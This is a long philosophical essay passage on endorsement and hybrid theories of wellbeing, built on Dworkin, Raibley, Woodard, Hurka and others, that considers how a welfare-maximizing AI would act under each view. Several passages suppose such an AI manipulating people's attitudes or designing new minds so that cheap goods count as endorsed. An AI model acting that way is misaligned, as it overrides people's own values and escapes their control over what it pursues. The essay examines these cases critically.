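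Some philosophers think that whatever a person endorses is good for her. Hybrid theorists think the thing must also be good independently of her endorsement. Many of the same arguments bear on both views, but a welfare maximizer would act very differently depending on which one it followed.

### The alienation objection

In 1986, Peter Railton gave the best-known statement of the idea behind the condition. He argued that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. A conception of her good that might fail to engage her at all would be "intolerably alienated". Ira's dutiful friendships are an example of a good that fails to engage the person who has it.

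Philosophers have made this demand in stronger and weaker forms, two of which Raibley quotes in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (2010). Connie Rosati holds that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. L. W. Sumner holds that a theory of welfare must make a person's wellbeing depend on what she cares about and regards as mattering. Ira was presumably capable of caring about his friends, so Rosati's condition allows that the friendships benefited him. Sumner's condition is harder for the friendships to meet, because they had nothing to do with what mattered to Ira.

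Raibley argues that hedonism and desire theory don't automatically meet Sumner's condition, even though pleasures and desires belong to the person who has them. On one version of desire theory he discusses, satisfying a desire benefits a person in proportion to how intensely she feels it. But someone in a restaurant may want the waiter to come back with the ketchup far more intensely than she wants to achieve her long-term goals. Compulsive hand-washers and drivers in a rage also have very intense desires. A desire theorist can say that satisfying these desires does harm later, but she has to accept that it is very good for the person at the time. Similarly, a hedonist would count the pleasure from electrical brain stimulation as a large benefit even to someone who finds the idea of it repugnant and frightening.

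Raibley proposes that a person does well to the extent that they have values, act successfully on them, and keep the physical and mental capacities that make their success more than luck. This view includes no list of objective goods, but it shows what approval might add to a hybrid theory. A maximizer that had to respect people's values could not count brain stimulation as a benefit to people who were horrified by the prospect.

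### Dworkin's case against imposed goods

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made endorsement central to his account of the good life, which he published in 1990 and returned to in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He distinguished volitional interests, which a person has only because he wants something, from critical interests, which are in things he would be making a mistake not to want. A person who wants to sail better has a volitional interest in doing so, while his interest in being close to his children is critical.

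Dworkin used endorsement to argue against what he called critical paternalism, which is coercing someone to make her life better by a standard she rejects. He thought that a government that forces an atheist to pray in order to improve her life defeats its own purpose, because prayer does not improve the life of a person who considers it pointless. He also gave the example of a misanthrope who gains little from being loved by many people because he considers their love worthless.

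Dworkin distinguished two views of how endorsement affects the value of a life. On the additive view, good things make a person's life better whatever she thinks of them, and her endorsement makes it better still. Dworkin held the constitutive view, on which nothing contributes to the value of her life without her endorsement. He reasoned that living well is a kind of performance. A brilliant dive has value even if it leaves the world unchanged, but only if someone is trying to dive. A person whom others push through the motions of a devout life is not leading one, any more than a person who falls off the board is diving.

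Dworkin also argued from integrity. A person has ethical integrity, in his sense, when she lives out of the conviction that her life is the right one for her. He held that a life that never achieves this cannot be better for someone than a life that does. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, takes integrity to be Dworkin's main argument and denies that it supports his opposition to paternalism. One reason for doubt is that integrity may be one good among several. Losing some of it could then be worthwhile for the sake of something else, and Dworkin would need a further argument that it always comes first.

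### When a person is wrong about what is worthwhile

Richard Arneson, who wrote "Cracked Foundations of Liberal Equality" in *Dworkin and His Critics*, is among the philosophers who reject the strict condition. They object mainly that convictions about value can be false, and it is odd that a false conviction could cancel a real good.

Suppose a woman brings up three children, loves them and delights in their company, but her sect has convinced her that only prayer has any value. She sees her family life as a weakness. If endorsement means believing that something is worthwhile, the strict condition implies that her children add nothing to her wellbeing. If integrity always comes first, she might even be better off leaving them so that she can pray. The theories in the previous section that require enjoyment avoid these implications, since she enjoys her children and they are worth enjoying.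 So a critic can accept that a good must engage the person who has it, but deny that she must believe it is valuable.

Wilkinson argues that for some important mistakes the condition is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wants. The mother is a possible example. Applying the condition to her is not credible, but if a defender exempts her because she is mistaken, a paternalist will say that the atheist is mistaken too.

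The defender might reply that the mother does endorse her family, whatever she says, because her love for them is a kind of approval. This seems right in her case. But if love and delight can count as approval even when they conflict with a person's stated convictions, then an atheist who is forced to attend church and comes to love the singing has endorsed that too, while still thinking it worthless. That is uncomfortable for anyone who wanted the endorsement condition to keep governments out of religion.

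Another reply is to require only informed endorsement, meaning what she would approve of if she were not making a mistake. If being informed includes knowing the truth about what is worthwhile, she would approve of her children, but also of everything else that is good. The condition would then exclude no goods, and a hybrid theory that contained it would give the same results as an objective list. If being informed means knowing only ordinary facts, the condition can still exclude things, but the mother may already know all the ordinary facts about her children and still think that only prayer matters.

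Defenders can also retreat to the additive view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that music lessons are worth 10 to a girl if she approves of them and card games are worth 3, but she approves only of the card games. If a good keeps half its value without approval, forcing her to take the lessons gives her 5, which is better than 3. If it keeps a tenth, the lessons give her only 1, and she should be left to play cards. The additive view can therefore recommend either coercion or leaving her alone, depending on how much value a good keeps without approval, and the idea of endorsement does not settle that. Still, some hybrid theorists accept this looser condition because they find it hard to believe that an unendorsed good is never worth anything.

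### Children and depression

A baby benefits from warmth, food and her mother's attention, but she has no convictions about any of them. If endorsement means a considered judgement, then on this view nothing benefits her. Raibley raises a similar objection to theories that identify welfare with a person's satisfaction with her life as a whole, which have difficulty with people who rarely or never evaluate their lives. His own theory seems to face the same objection, since it requires a person to have values, and a baby has only desires and enjoyments.

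A defender could count liking as endorsement in small children, so that being held benefits a baby who likes it. But most people think learning to read is good for a six-year-old who hates it. They may only mean that reading will be useful to her later. It is harder to say whether an early love of stories, or the kindness she learns by being made to share, is also good for her in itself.

The informed version gives an answer, but it depends on what the six-year-old would approve of if she understood what reading offers, and nobody who understood that would be much like a six-year-old. Raibley makes a general form of this objection to theories that appeal to a person's better-informed counterpart, arguing that the counterpart may be so different from the actual person that her preferences are not a reliable guide to the actual person's good.

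Alternatively, a defender could say that the reading lessons benefit the child if she approves of them as an adult. This seems closer to how parents think. But if one girl dies at seven and her classmate grows up to approve of the lessons, this view implies that the lessons benefited only the classmate, even though the two girls' lives were alike until then.

Depression is a different kind of case, because a depressed adult can still judge what is valuable. Suppose a woman with close friends and work she is good at spends a year believing that none of it is worth anything. The strict condition, applied to her actual attitudes, implies that her friendships do not benefit her during that year. This is somewhat plausible, since it fits what many depressed people report and may be part of what makes depression so bad. But the condition also implies that a friend who sits with her every week benefits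 her only by helping her recover or by keeping the friendship alive until she does.

Most people who favour informed endorsement would say that a depressed woman who does not value her friendships would approve of them if she were well. That is probably true, but recovering is different from learning facts. She may already know that her friends are loyal and her work is useful. To discount her present judgement, the theorist has to claim that depression distorts a person's view of what is worthwhile, and then explain why cheerfulness does not.

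Depression may also take away a person's concern for himself without impairing his judgement of what is good for him. Hershenov (2016) retells David Velleman's story of a man who has done something horrible, loathes himself as worthless, and stops caring about his own good. He can still recognize that certain things are in his interest, but he doesn't value his interests, because he doesn't value himself. He therefore endorses a great deal if endorsing something means judging it good for him, but nothing if it means caring about having it. Sumner's condition seems to require caring. Rosati's requires only that he be capable of caring, which he may well be, so it allows that a good meal or a visit from his sister benefits him even now.

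### Changing one's mind

People's actual views also change, and Wilkinson argues that no interpretation of Dworkin's condition gives sensible judgements when they do.

Suppose parents force their son to practise the violin for two hours a day until he is eighteen. He hates it and thinks it worthless. At forty he is a violinist and is glad they did it. If the only attitude that counts is the one he had at the time, the practice did him no good in itself, and he is wrong to feel that those years were well spent. If his later attitude counts, the practice did benefit him, and other imposed regimes may also be beneficial if enough people come to endorse them.

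The reverse can also happen. Suppose a missionary spends thirty years in work she believes in, loses her faith at sixty, and thinks until her death at sixty-five that it was all a waste. If her latest view counts, she lost thirty years of benefits when she changed her mind, and her life would have been better if she had died at fifty-nine. If her view at the time counts, her later judgement doesn't affect the value of those years, and the violinist's later gratitude doesn't affect the value of his. A theorist could count whichever attitude is positive, and so credit both the missionary's early faith and the violinist's late gratitude. But then one moment of approval at any time would be enough for a life to count as endorsed.

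Philosophers who write about dementia face the same choice with more at stake. Franklin-Hall (2024) points out in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that people do not ordinarily consult what someone used to care about to work out what is best for her. But it is less clear that they should ignore her former values when dementia has made her lose her grip on them. Dworkin thought that her earlier convictions still define her good. On his view, relatives who follow the instructions she wrote while competent, and refuse treatment she now seems content to have, are doing what is best for her as well as respecting her choice.

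*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* defends the more traditional view that respect for a patient's autonomy can conflict with concern for her good. Respect may require doctors to follow the directive of a patient called Rupina even if this is not good for her as she is now. If the two are separate, some of the appeal of Dworkin's endorsement condition may come from the thought that it is wrong to override people, which can be true even when overriding them would do them good.

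A welfare maximizer's reasons depend heavily on which of a person's attitudes count. If her final view of her life determines whether its goods benefited her, the maximizer has a strong reason to ensure she approves in her last hour and a much weaker reason to care what she thinks before then. If her earliest settled convictions count, it has a reason to shape them early and give her a life that matches them.

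### Manufactured approval

A case of Parfit's, which Raibley quotes, shows why it is dangerous to reward the satisfaction of whatever desires a person has. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you ample supplies, so you can always satisfy it in time, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

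Suppose you are addicted to a drug, and each morning's injection satisfies a desire of strength 10. You also have a desire of strength 3 not to be an addict, and a desire of strength 1 not to have to carry the drug around. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, the addiction makes you better off by 6 a day, or 2,190 a year. Almost nobody would take the drug on these terms. Raibley thinks the case shows that a person may not care about what she desires, and that satisfying such desires need not benefit her. Parfit thought that a desire theorist should count a person's preferences about how her life as a whole goes, and hardly anyone prefers an addict's life.

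The endorsement condition deals with the drug in much the same way, because you don't approve of being an addict or of what you get from it. But this works only as long as what you approve of doesn't change, and anyone who can give you a desire can presumably also make you approve of it. Parfit could add a second drug to the syringe that makes you glad to be an addict and convinced that a morning injection is part of any worthwhile life. You would then endorse the injections, and your preferences about your life as a whole would favour them.

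Arneson raises a similar problem with a planner who can shape what people come to want. If their good consists in getting what they want, the planner should give them desires that are easy to satisfy. This case is more realistic than Parfit's drug, since parents and schools cannot avoid shaping desires. They cannot just provide what a newborn already wants. Most parents who try to bring up a child to love music rather than collecting bottle tops think that music is more worth loving.

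A hybrid theory with an endorsement condition can agree with the parents, which gives it an advantage over theories on which approval is enough. An AI that maximized only approval could fill the world with minds that approve of having had a red button pressed. If the thing a person approves of must also be good, neither their approval nor your gladness about the injections adds to wellbeing. The AI would have to provide knowledge, friendship or something else worth having.

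If the maximizer can change what a person endorses, she no longer has much say in which goods she gets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman loves her garden, which is worth 4, and doesn't care for mathematics, which would be worth 10 if she approved of it. A maximizer that cannot change her attitudes gives her the garden. If it can change them using resources that would otherwise be worth 1, it makes her approve of mathematics and gives her that instead, for a net value of 9. The endorsement condition was supposed to stop others from imposing goods on her. But when the gain from switching to a better good exceeds the value of the resources needed to change her attitude, the maximizer still imposes the good and also makes her approve of it.

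The result might not satisfy everyone who started with a pure theory. An objective-list theorist would find the world full of the goods on her list. But people can approve of something without taking pleasure in it, as the example of the woman nursing her father showed, and the condition doesn't require the maximizer to provide pleasure. A hedonist could therefore see very little value in a world of people who soberly approve of their achievements, in which case the hybrid would fail the outcome test.

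*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, considers whether changing someone's attitudes to raise her welfare is good for her, and answers several defences of the idea. One defence is that people are sometimes wrong about what is best for them. The essay replies that correcting someone who neglects or misjudges attitudes she has, or will have, is quite different from replacing those attitudes. Another possible response is to grant that the manipulation would be better for her and prohibit it anyway. But it would be odd to refuse, for a person's own sake, to do what is better for her. This is a good objection to adding a separate rule against manipulation without changing the theory of wellbeing, although someone who thinks people have rights that hold even when violating them would benefit them may not find the refusal odd.

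The essay also considers the response that nobody can compare a person's welfare before and after such a deep change. If so, welfare would give us no reason to manipulate her, but also no reason to prevent the manipulation. The essay answers the objection that such cases are too unrealistic by arguing that people will be reasonably likely to be able to reprogram artificial minds.

### Reflection left intact

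Dworkin anticipated part of this difficulty. He conceded that coercion might improve someone's life if she came to endorse the change. Hypnosis, brainwashing and threats can produce sincere endorsement, but he did not count it as genuine if the method reduced the person's ability to think critically about the change. This condition deals with your gladness about the injections, assuming the second drug works by disabling your judgement, and with most of what a crude maximizer would do to a gardener.

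*Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) argues that Dworkin makes this concession and then limits it arbitrarily. It adds that he concentrates on profound ethical convictions and overlooks how often people hold convictions they have hardly thought about, and that the law inevitably helps shape them. Suppose a man dislikes opera only because everyone in his family did. If new friends lead him to like it in the same unthinking way, Dworkin's rule would have to accept the change, because he was not reflecting before and so they have not reduced his reflection. A stricter rule might require people to have actually reflected, but then much of the approval people already give to their lives would not count.

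It is also unclear what it means to leave someone's reflection intact. An antidepressant may change what a person thinks is worthwhile without giving her any reasons, and it acts directly on the brain, as Parfit's drugs do. Yet most people would say that it restores her ability to reflect. A maximizer could say the same of whatever it gave the gardener, and add that she now thinks more clearly than ever about mathematics. Telling the two cases apart requires a standard for good reflection that does not depend only on what the person concludes after the treatment.

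This standard may be a further objective element in the theory. Suppose a woman in a town with one employer dislikes her job and asks a hypnotist to make her love it. She approves of the treatment beforehand and of the job afterwards, and the job is worth doing. If Dworkin's rule means that her approval doesn't count, it excludes her attitudes at every stage of her life and works like an item on an objective list, which matters whatever her attitude to it. If her request is enough to make the approval genuine, the rule takes her attitudes into account, but the maximizer then only needs to get people to ask for such treatment.

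A defender can say that the rule concerns which attitudes are really the woman's, not what is good for her. Sumner has a requirement of this kind. He thinks welfare consists in a person's being satisfied with her life, provided her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. This is partly right, since an answer that someone else dictates to you doesn't show what you think. But all attitudes have causes outside the person, and people who agree on how a conviction arose can still disagree about whether it is really hers. Whether or not the rule amounts to an extra good, somebody has to decide which causes are acceptable.

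The rule is also not neutral between the theories. For a hedonist, a hypnotized worker's pleasure is as good as any other pleasure. An unrestricted desire theorist doesn't care where a desire came from. On most objective lists, the worth of a friendship doesn't depend on how the friends came to approve of it. These views give no reason to accept that approval counts only when it comes from intact reflection, so a designer who builds the rule into a maximizer fails the neutrality test to that extent, though she may still be right to build it in.

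### Guidance that people have asked for

*Positive Alignment*, whose many authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, applies a version of the endorsement condition to AI systems. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them align their moment-to-moment behavior with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. The paper argues that individuals and communities should be able to choose the goals a system pursues, so that some can have a system that simply follows instructions and others can have one that supports their long-term development. It also warns against systems with hidden normative beliefs that steer people in opaque ways and present this as benevolence.

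This proposal is attractive in the case of the gambler at the roulette table, who can ask a system to help him stay away. His authorization is better evidence of what he cares about than his behaviour. The proposal works here because his goal existed before the system began to influence him. But after several years of advice from the same system, his higher-order goals may partly reflect that advice, and his renewed consent is then weaker evidence that the guidance suits him. The paper reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month, so even a small influence of this kind could change what many people approve of.

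Designers could measure success by the goals a person had before she started using the system. This would remove the system's incentive to change her goals, but it would also count ordinary learning as a failure. A student may ask for a tutor because she hopes to come to care about things that mean nothing to her yet. Someone would have to decide which changes in her goals count as education, and her earlier goals may be too vague to settle that.

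The problem is clearest with new minds, because nobody can ask for their consent before they exist. Dworkin's rule concerns changes that reduce a person's ability to reflect, and a designer who builds a mind that reflects very well and deeply loves mathematics has reduced nobody's ability. The mind may examine this love for centuries and approve of it every time. Human beings did not choose to love their children either, and few people think that this makes the love less their own. A maximizer could therefore follow the rule, leave every living person's judgement alone, and put nearly all its resources into minds it has designed to approve of whichever goods take the fewest resources to supply.

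## Composites in which each part counts alone and strengthens the other

A theorist who finds the joint requirement too strict can say that enjoyment and worth each benefit a person alone and benefit her more in combination. Such a theory is an amplifying hybrid.

Woodard expects that any theory that makes several conditions necessary will face counterexamples in which one condition seems to be enough, such as Ajay's nightcap and Sarch's achiever who can't feel pleasure. He suggests that hybrid theorists may therefore want to look for alternatives.

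Steven Wall and David Sobel, who defend a looser hybrid, have a more general argument against requiring a favourable attitude. The requirement rests on the alienation objection, but it seems just as alienating if something a person cares about less does her more good than something she cares about more. Suppose a woman slightly prefers card games to the piano, and the piano is worth far more. Any theory that lets worth do more than break ties between things she likes equally will imply, in some such case, that the piano benefits her more. A hybrid theorist who gives worth this role has therefore already accepted some alienation, and Wall and Sobel see no reason to accept this kind but rule out benefits from things a person has no favourable attitude toward. The argument isn't conclusive, because it is easier to believe that you have misjudged how much good something does you than that it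 does you good while you feel nothing for it.

### Woodard's two graphs

Woodard illustrates the looser structure with a toy theory about a single thing in a person's life. E is how much she enjoys the thing and G is how good it is. Her wellbeing from it, W, is the contribution of her enjoyment plus the contribution of the goodness:

W = Ec + Gc.

So far this is ordinary addition. The theory becomes a hybrid because Ec and Gc each depend on both E and G.

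Woodard's first graph shows how much enjoyment contributes as it increases, with separate lines for things whose goodness is 0, 1, 2 and 3. A given amount of enjoyment contributes more when the thing is better. It contributes something even when the thing is worthless, whereas under the joint requirement it would contribute nothing. The second graph shows how much goodness contributes as it increases, with lines for enjoyment of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Goodness contributes more when there is more enjoyment, and it contributes something even when there is none.

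Woodard gives no formula, but a simple one fits his description. Let each unit of enjoyment count for 1 + G, and each unit of goodness for 1 + E. Then

W = E(1 + G) + G(1 + E) = E + G + 2EG.

The table uses invented amounts to compare this composite with a plain sum, which is a pluralist formula, and a product, which satisfies the joint requirement.

| Case | E | G | Sum | Product | Toy theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
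| Delight in counting grains of sand | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Important knowledge that bores its owner | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mild pleasure in a deep friendship | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Delight in a deep friendship | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 24 |

Extra enjoyment has two effects in this theory. If a person's enjoyment of the friendship rises from 2 to 3, the contribution of her enjoyment goes up by 4. The contribution of the friendship's goodness goes up by 3, because she is now on a higher line in the second graph, so her total rises by 7.

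The formula splits the bonus for combining enjoyment and goodness, which is 18 in the last row, equally between them. The split doesn't affect the totals, which would be the same if enjoyment got the whole bonus. Woodard points out that Parfit conflated two separable assumptions. The first is that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and the second is that what each part contributes doesn't depend on the others. The toy theory keeps the first assumption and drops the second.

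One case favours this structure over the joint requirement. Woodard compares a life that contains many pleasures in worthless things, and nothing else of value, with an otherwise identical life without pleasure. The joint requirement puts both at zero. The toy theory ranks the pleasant life higher, and still ranks delight in a friend above equal delight in sand, which Bentham's hedonism can't do. Woodard wants to show only that factors can interact without each being necessary, and doesn't claim that relationships this simple are true. The factors needn't include an attitude either. Someone might think that knowledge and virtue each have some value alone and enormous value together.

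Hurka thinks Woodard misdescribes such theories. In Hurka's view, only a fitting pleasure can be part of the valuable whole, so pleasure in worthless things isn't a smaller amount of the same component. If it does a person any good, it does so simply as pleasure, which belongs on the list as a separate item. This criticism matters for explaining why things are good, but it often makes no difference to the score, because E in the formula above could stand for the value of pleasure as such and 2EG for the extra value of a pleasure that fits. The scores differ for fitting attitudes that are unpleasant, such as regret at a failure. Hurka finds it most plausible that these could add value too, if fit adds any value at all, but Woodard's toy theory has no term for that value.

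A hybrid can also let only one of the two parts count alone. Hurka suggests that Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures can be read this way. On this reading, every pleasure has some value and reading poetry without pleasure has none, but pleasure in poetry is worth more than an equal pleasure in something lower. In the notation above, this would be E + EG. A theorist could instead choose G + EG, so that knowledge counts alone, pleasure doesn't, and taking pleasure in knowledge makes the knowledge worth more.

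### Making scarce goods count for more

Hurka suggests a balancing view as a possible improvement on a simple sum. On this view, one good is worth more relative to another when a person has had less of it. The weighting depends on the amounts of each good across a whole life rather than on the person's response to each thing in it.

Suppose a life's score is the square root of its units of pleasure plus the square root of its units of knowledge. A woman with 100 units of pleasure and 1 of knowledge scores 11. One more unit of knowledge would raise her score by about 0.41, while eight more units of pleasure would raise it by only 0.39. If she had 1 unit of pleasure and 100 of knowledge, one more unit of pleasure would raise her score more than eight more units of knowledge would.

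This accounts for Sarch's achiever better than a joint requirement based on enjoyment does. On the balancing view, his achievements did him some good, but even a tiny amount of pleasure would have added more value than any one of them. His life can therefore seem badly lacking even though his achievements are worth having. Hurka thinks people who deny that such achievements have value may be reacting to the missing pleasure.

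Unlike the joint requirement, balancing doesn't require the pleasure to be about the achievement. A scholar who hates her subject could improve a lopsided life by taking up dancing. Balancing also fits different formulas, some of which are not hybrids. In the square-root example, one part of the score depends only on pleasure and another only on knowledge, so the theory is still pluralist, although the relative value of the two goods changes. If the score were the square root of the product of pleasure and knowledge, the scarcer good would still be the more valuable one to add. But then a life with no knowledge would score zero however pleasant it was, and neither good would count alone.

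### Hawkins's line for mood

Jennifer Hawkins proposed a hybrid in 2010 that combines two of a person's own responses, her mood (or more broadly how she feels) and her informed preferences, and needs no list of objective goods. Woodard reports that Hawkins was responding to two reasons for wanting wellbeing to depend on the subject. Desire theorists want to give authority to a person's own evaluations, while hedonists want to give it to her experience. The two can conflict when someone prefers a life that would make her miserable.

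Hawkins's solution starts by ranking a person's possible lives by how she feels in them. Below some point on this scale, her mood is bad enough to distort her judgements of value, as when depression convinces her that everything in her life is worthless. Hawkins calls this point the "limiting line for affect". Informed preferences have priority over mood in ranking her lives above the line, and mood has priority below it.

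Suppose, with invented numbers, that mood runs from 0 to 10 and the line is at 4. A novelist could finish her book at a mood of 6 or give it up and be at 8. She prefers to finish it, and since both moods are above the line, finishing is better for her. A depressed woman could stay alone in bed, which she prefers, at a mood of 2, or have a friend sit with her, which raises her mood to 3. Both moods are below the line, so the friend's visit is better for her. The strict endorsement condition couldn't count such a visit as a benefit in itself. Hawkins's theory can, without asking what she would think if she were well.

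Here a person's mood determines whether mood or preference matters more, whereas in the toy theory enjoyment and goodness strengthen each other by degrees. The position of the line is therefore very important. If the priority of mood below the line is absolute, a life at 3.9 in which a person gets everything she prefers is worse for her than a life at 4 in which she gets none of it. It is also unclear why only low moods should disqualify a judgement. Someone in a manic state may feel wonderful and prefer to give away her savings. The line would not disqualify that preference, though the requirement that preferences be informed might.

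### Letting either condition suffice

Wall and Sobel call their theory a robust hybrid because it gives substantial roles both to objective goods and to a person's likings. They think that most so-called hybrids, including Kagan's, are really objective theories, since an attitude counts only if its object deserves it. Hurka reaches a similar conclusion, but Wall and Sobel respond by letting likings count even when nothing in the object warrants them.

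Wall and Sobel's simplest cases are matters of taste. Suppose you like two whiskies, Lagavulin and Talisker, but greatly prefer Lagavulin, and your choice makes no difference to anything of objective value. They think the Lagavulin is better for you because you like it more. A joint requirement implies that neither whisky benefits you, unless its defender can find something objectively good about drinking whisky, and even then the two might be equally good. Wall and Sobel argue that once such likings count, there is no good reason to count only likings for sensations. They think an informed desire should also count, at least if it doesn't conflict with objective values.

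They also hold that objective goods can benefit people who don't care for them. If a child has to do something she dislikes, they think practising the violin is better for her than doing something pointless, even if she never comes to appreciate the violin. She would benefit more if she loved it. Because liking a good can increase what it contributes, the theory is an amplifying hybrid and not just a list of goods with likings added.

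Wall and Sobel (2025) extend the approach to what they call hybrid goods, single elements of wellbeing that combine value from unwarranted liking with value from objective features. One of their examples is Rawls's grass counter. Suppose two men count blades of grass all afternoon, and one enjoys it while the other is indifferent. Wall and Sobel have argued that an adviser who cared about someone for his own sake would care which afternoon he had, so the liking must do some good although the grass doesn't merit it. On the joint requirement, both afternoons are worth nothing. Their other example, friendship, has more objective value. Your friend's loyalty may make the friendship worth having, but you could have met other people who are just as loyal, so your greater fondness for him isn't a response to greater merit. If such fondness can add value of its own, it may also make one of two good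 but incomparable options better for a particular person.

Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, gives the most inclusive version. On this theory, something is good for a person in the basic sense if she cares about it sufficiently and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes, or both. Van Weelden's main complaint about other theories is that they leave things out. A theory that requires both conditions excludes worthwhile things a person doesn't care about, as well as things she cares about that have no independent worth. The disjunctive theory includes a friendship someone has no favourable attitude towards and, for example, a man's thirty-year project of walking every street in his city, whether or not that is objectively worthwhile.

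Van Weelden counts desires that are stable, lasting and integrated into the person's conception of himself, even if they aren't well informed or aimed at anything valuable. This excludes a passing craving for ketchup, but it seems to include the icicle fanatic's desire if he sees knocking down icicles as part of who he is. The joint requirement gives Kraut's verdict on that case, and a theorist who accepts the disjunctive theory has to be willing to give up that verdict.

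The definition specifies which things benefit a person but not how much. It doesn't imply that knowledge she cares about is worth more than the value of the knowledge plus that of getting something she cares about. If it is worth exactly that sum, the two sources of value don't interact, and the theory is a hybrid only in the loose sense that it draws on both subjective and objective theories. Van Weelden thinks we shouldn't expect general principles for weighing the goods, and that people must judge trade-offs case by case. He grants that a simple theory would be preferable, other things being equal, but says the truth may be complicated. This is a reasonable position for a philosopher, but it leaves the designer of a welfare maximizer with no way to score outcomes that nobody has judged.

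Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, defends another hybrid without the joint requirement, and warns that a theory with more sources of wellbeing may also have more sources of ill-being. She responds by also counting the order of events, so that later good can redeem earlier suffering and reduce how much it detracts from a life. Van Weelden accepts that the same thing can be both good and bad for a person. For example, a man who learns that his father committed a terrible crime might benefit from knowing it and also be worse off because he hates knowing it. The strict joint requirement avoids this conflict, because knowledge he hates doesn't benefit him.

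### Immense pleasure

Any theory that lets pleasure count alone has to account for lives with a great deal of it. Hurka admits that even on a balancing view, a life with immense pleasure and no objective goods could be ideal, as could one with vast knowledge and no pleasure. Balancing raises the amount of pleasure needed to make up for missing knowledge, but that amount is still finite. In the square-root example, 10,000 units of pleasure with no knowledge score 100, the same as 2,500 units of each, and any more pleasure makes the life without knowledge better.

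Hurka adds that for most people in most circumstances, the best available life would still contain a mix of goods. This is plausible for human beings, who cannot get immense amounts of pleasure, but it is less reassuring if an agent could create minds that can.

The toy theory has the same feature, since the line for worthless things keeps rising. Hawkins's theory doesn't, because above her line more pleasure can't outweigh what a person prefers, although the person may prefer pleasure. Wall and Sobel offer a different safeguard by distinguishing what benefits a person from what makes her life a good one. They claim that a life is good only if it is acceptable from both the objective and the subjective point of view. A pointless or debased life isn't a good one for the person living it, however much pleasure it contains, and great suffering can ruin a life full of achievement. This explains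 why mindless bliss isn't a good life, but it doesn't settle how to rank lives. Pleasure still benefits the person in a pointless life, so that life might keep getting better without ever becoming good. Wall and Sobel also admit that their notion of a good life is somewhat vague. To ensure that mindless bliss never outranks a good life, a theorist would have to limit what pleasure can contribute by itself, or rank every good life above every life that isn't.

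### Flourishing without a formula

*Positive Alignment*, the May 2026 paper that declines to choose among four families of theory, also relies on interaction between their elements but offers no formula. It argues that a system trained on one proxy for wellbeing, such as happiness or productivity, may distort what it is meant to serve, and that the dimensions of flourishing trade off differently across cultures and stages of life. It concludes that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal".

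They nevertheless want to make flourishing a technical target. They suggest training methods that optimize traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately, along with reward models that can represent tensions between values such as honesty and comfort. For short-term measurement, they propose tracking changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. They also propose counting a system as successful when it helps someone finish a task and build the skills to do it alone.

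The paper doesn't specify whether the elements also affect one another's value. The interactions it describes are mostly causal, and a pluralist who adds up separate goods can accept those. On an amplifying hybrid theory, satisfaction would also be worth more to a virtuous person. The paper gives no example that would distinguish these views, and no exchange rate for cases in which the elements conflict.

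They list other unanswered questions, including which values to promote, who should specify them, how to balance conflicting conceptions of the good life, and what standards to measure success by. They would leave much of this to users and communities, because they think any central definition of the good life would become paternalistic or authoritarian. They also concede that when values fundamentally conflict, designing an AI system is "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

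These gaps matter less for an assistant whose user can object than for an agent that has to rank whole futures, but they still matter. Suppose a student asks for the answer to a problem and will stop using the system if it makes her work for it. Giving her the answer satisfies her now, while withholding it may build a skill she says she wants. The paper would probably recommend finding out what she has authorized the system to do, but she may have authorized it both to save her time and to make her better at mathematics. Either giving her the answer or refusing could then count as supporting her flourishing as the paper describes it.

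## Combining theories out of uncertainty

Someone may think that wellbeing consists only of pleasure, only of satisfied desires, or only of objective goods, but not know which. If she therefore has an AI give some weight to each theory, her rule is a hedge. It can look just like a hybrid theory of wellbeing, but it reflects her uncertainty rather than a belief that wellbeing has several parts.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) asks how people should act when they know the relevant facts but not which moral theory is correct, and two of its examples are about wellbeing. In one, Charlie firmly believes in hedonism but thinks an objective-list theory might be true. Someone offers him the experience machine, which would make his life feel slightly more pleasant but leave him without real friends or achievements. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think there is a sense in which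 he should refuse even if hedonism is true, because he would be taking a large risk for a small gain.

Rebecca thinks two theories of wellbeing are equally likely. On one, a life is good to the degree that it is pleasant, and on the other, to the degree that it involves self-realization. She can choose a decadent life with almost no self-realization, a secluded life of study with almost no pleasure, or a third life with one cocktail fewer than the first and one morning of contemplation fewer than the second. The third is clearly the sensible choice, although she knows it isn't the best life on either theory.

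So Rebecca shouldn't just pick a theory and follow it. Following the most probable theory would also make her choices depend on how she counts theories. If she gives hedonism 40% and an objective list 60%, she follows the list. If she then notices that there are two slightly different lists and gives each 30%, she has to follow hedonism, even though she is still 60% confident that some list is right.

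The philosopher Brian Weatherson denies that people ought to hedge about their own good. In his example, Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows that the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it, and he thinks there is a small chance that appreciating beauty benefits people in itself. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit would take time Bob could spend on something more enjoyable. They think that if he had two equally easy routes home, and one passed great architecture, he should take that one. This seems right, but it shows only that a small chance of a benefit can decide between options that are otherwise equally good.

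### Weighting theories by their probability

When people can compare different theories' scores, MacAskill and colleagues think they should treat uncertainty about theories like any other risk. That means scoring each option on each theory, multiplying each score by the probability that the theory is true, and adding the results. Suppose Rebecca's decadent life scores 100 on hedonism and 0 on the self-realization theory, the secluded life scores 0 and 100, and the middle path scores 99 on both. If the two theories are equally likely to be true, the first two lives get 50 and the middle path gets 99.

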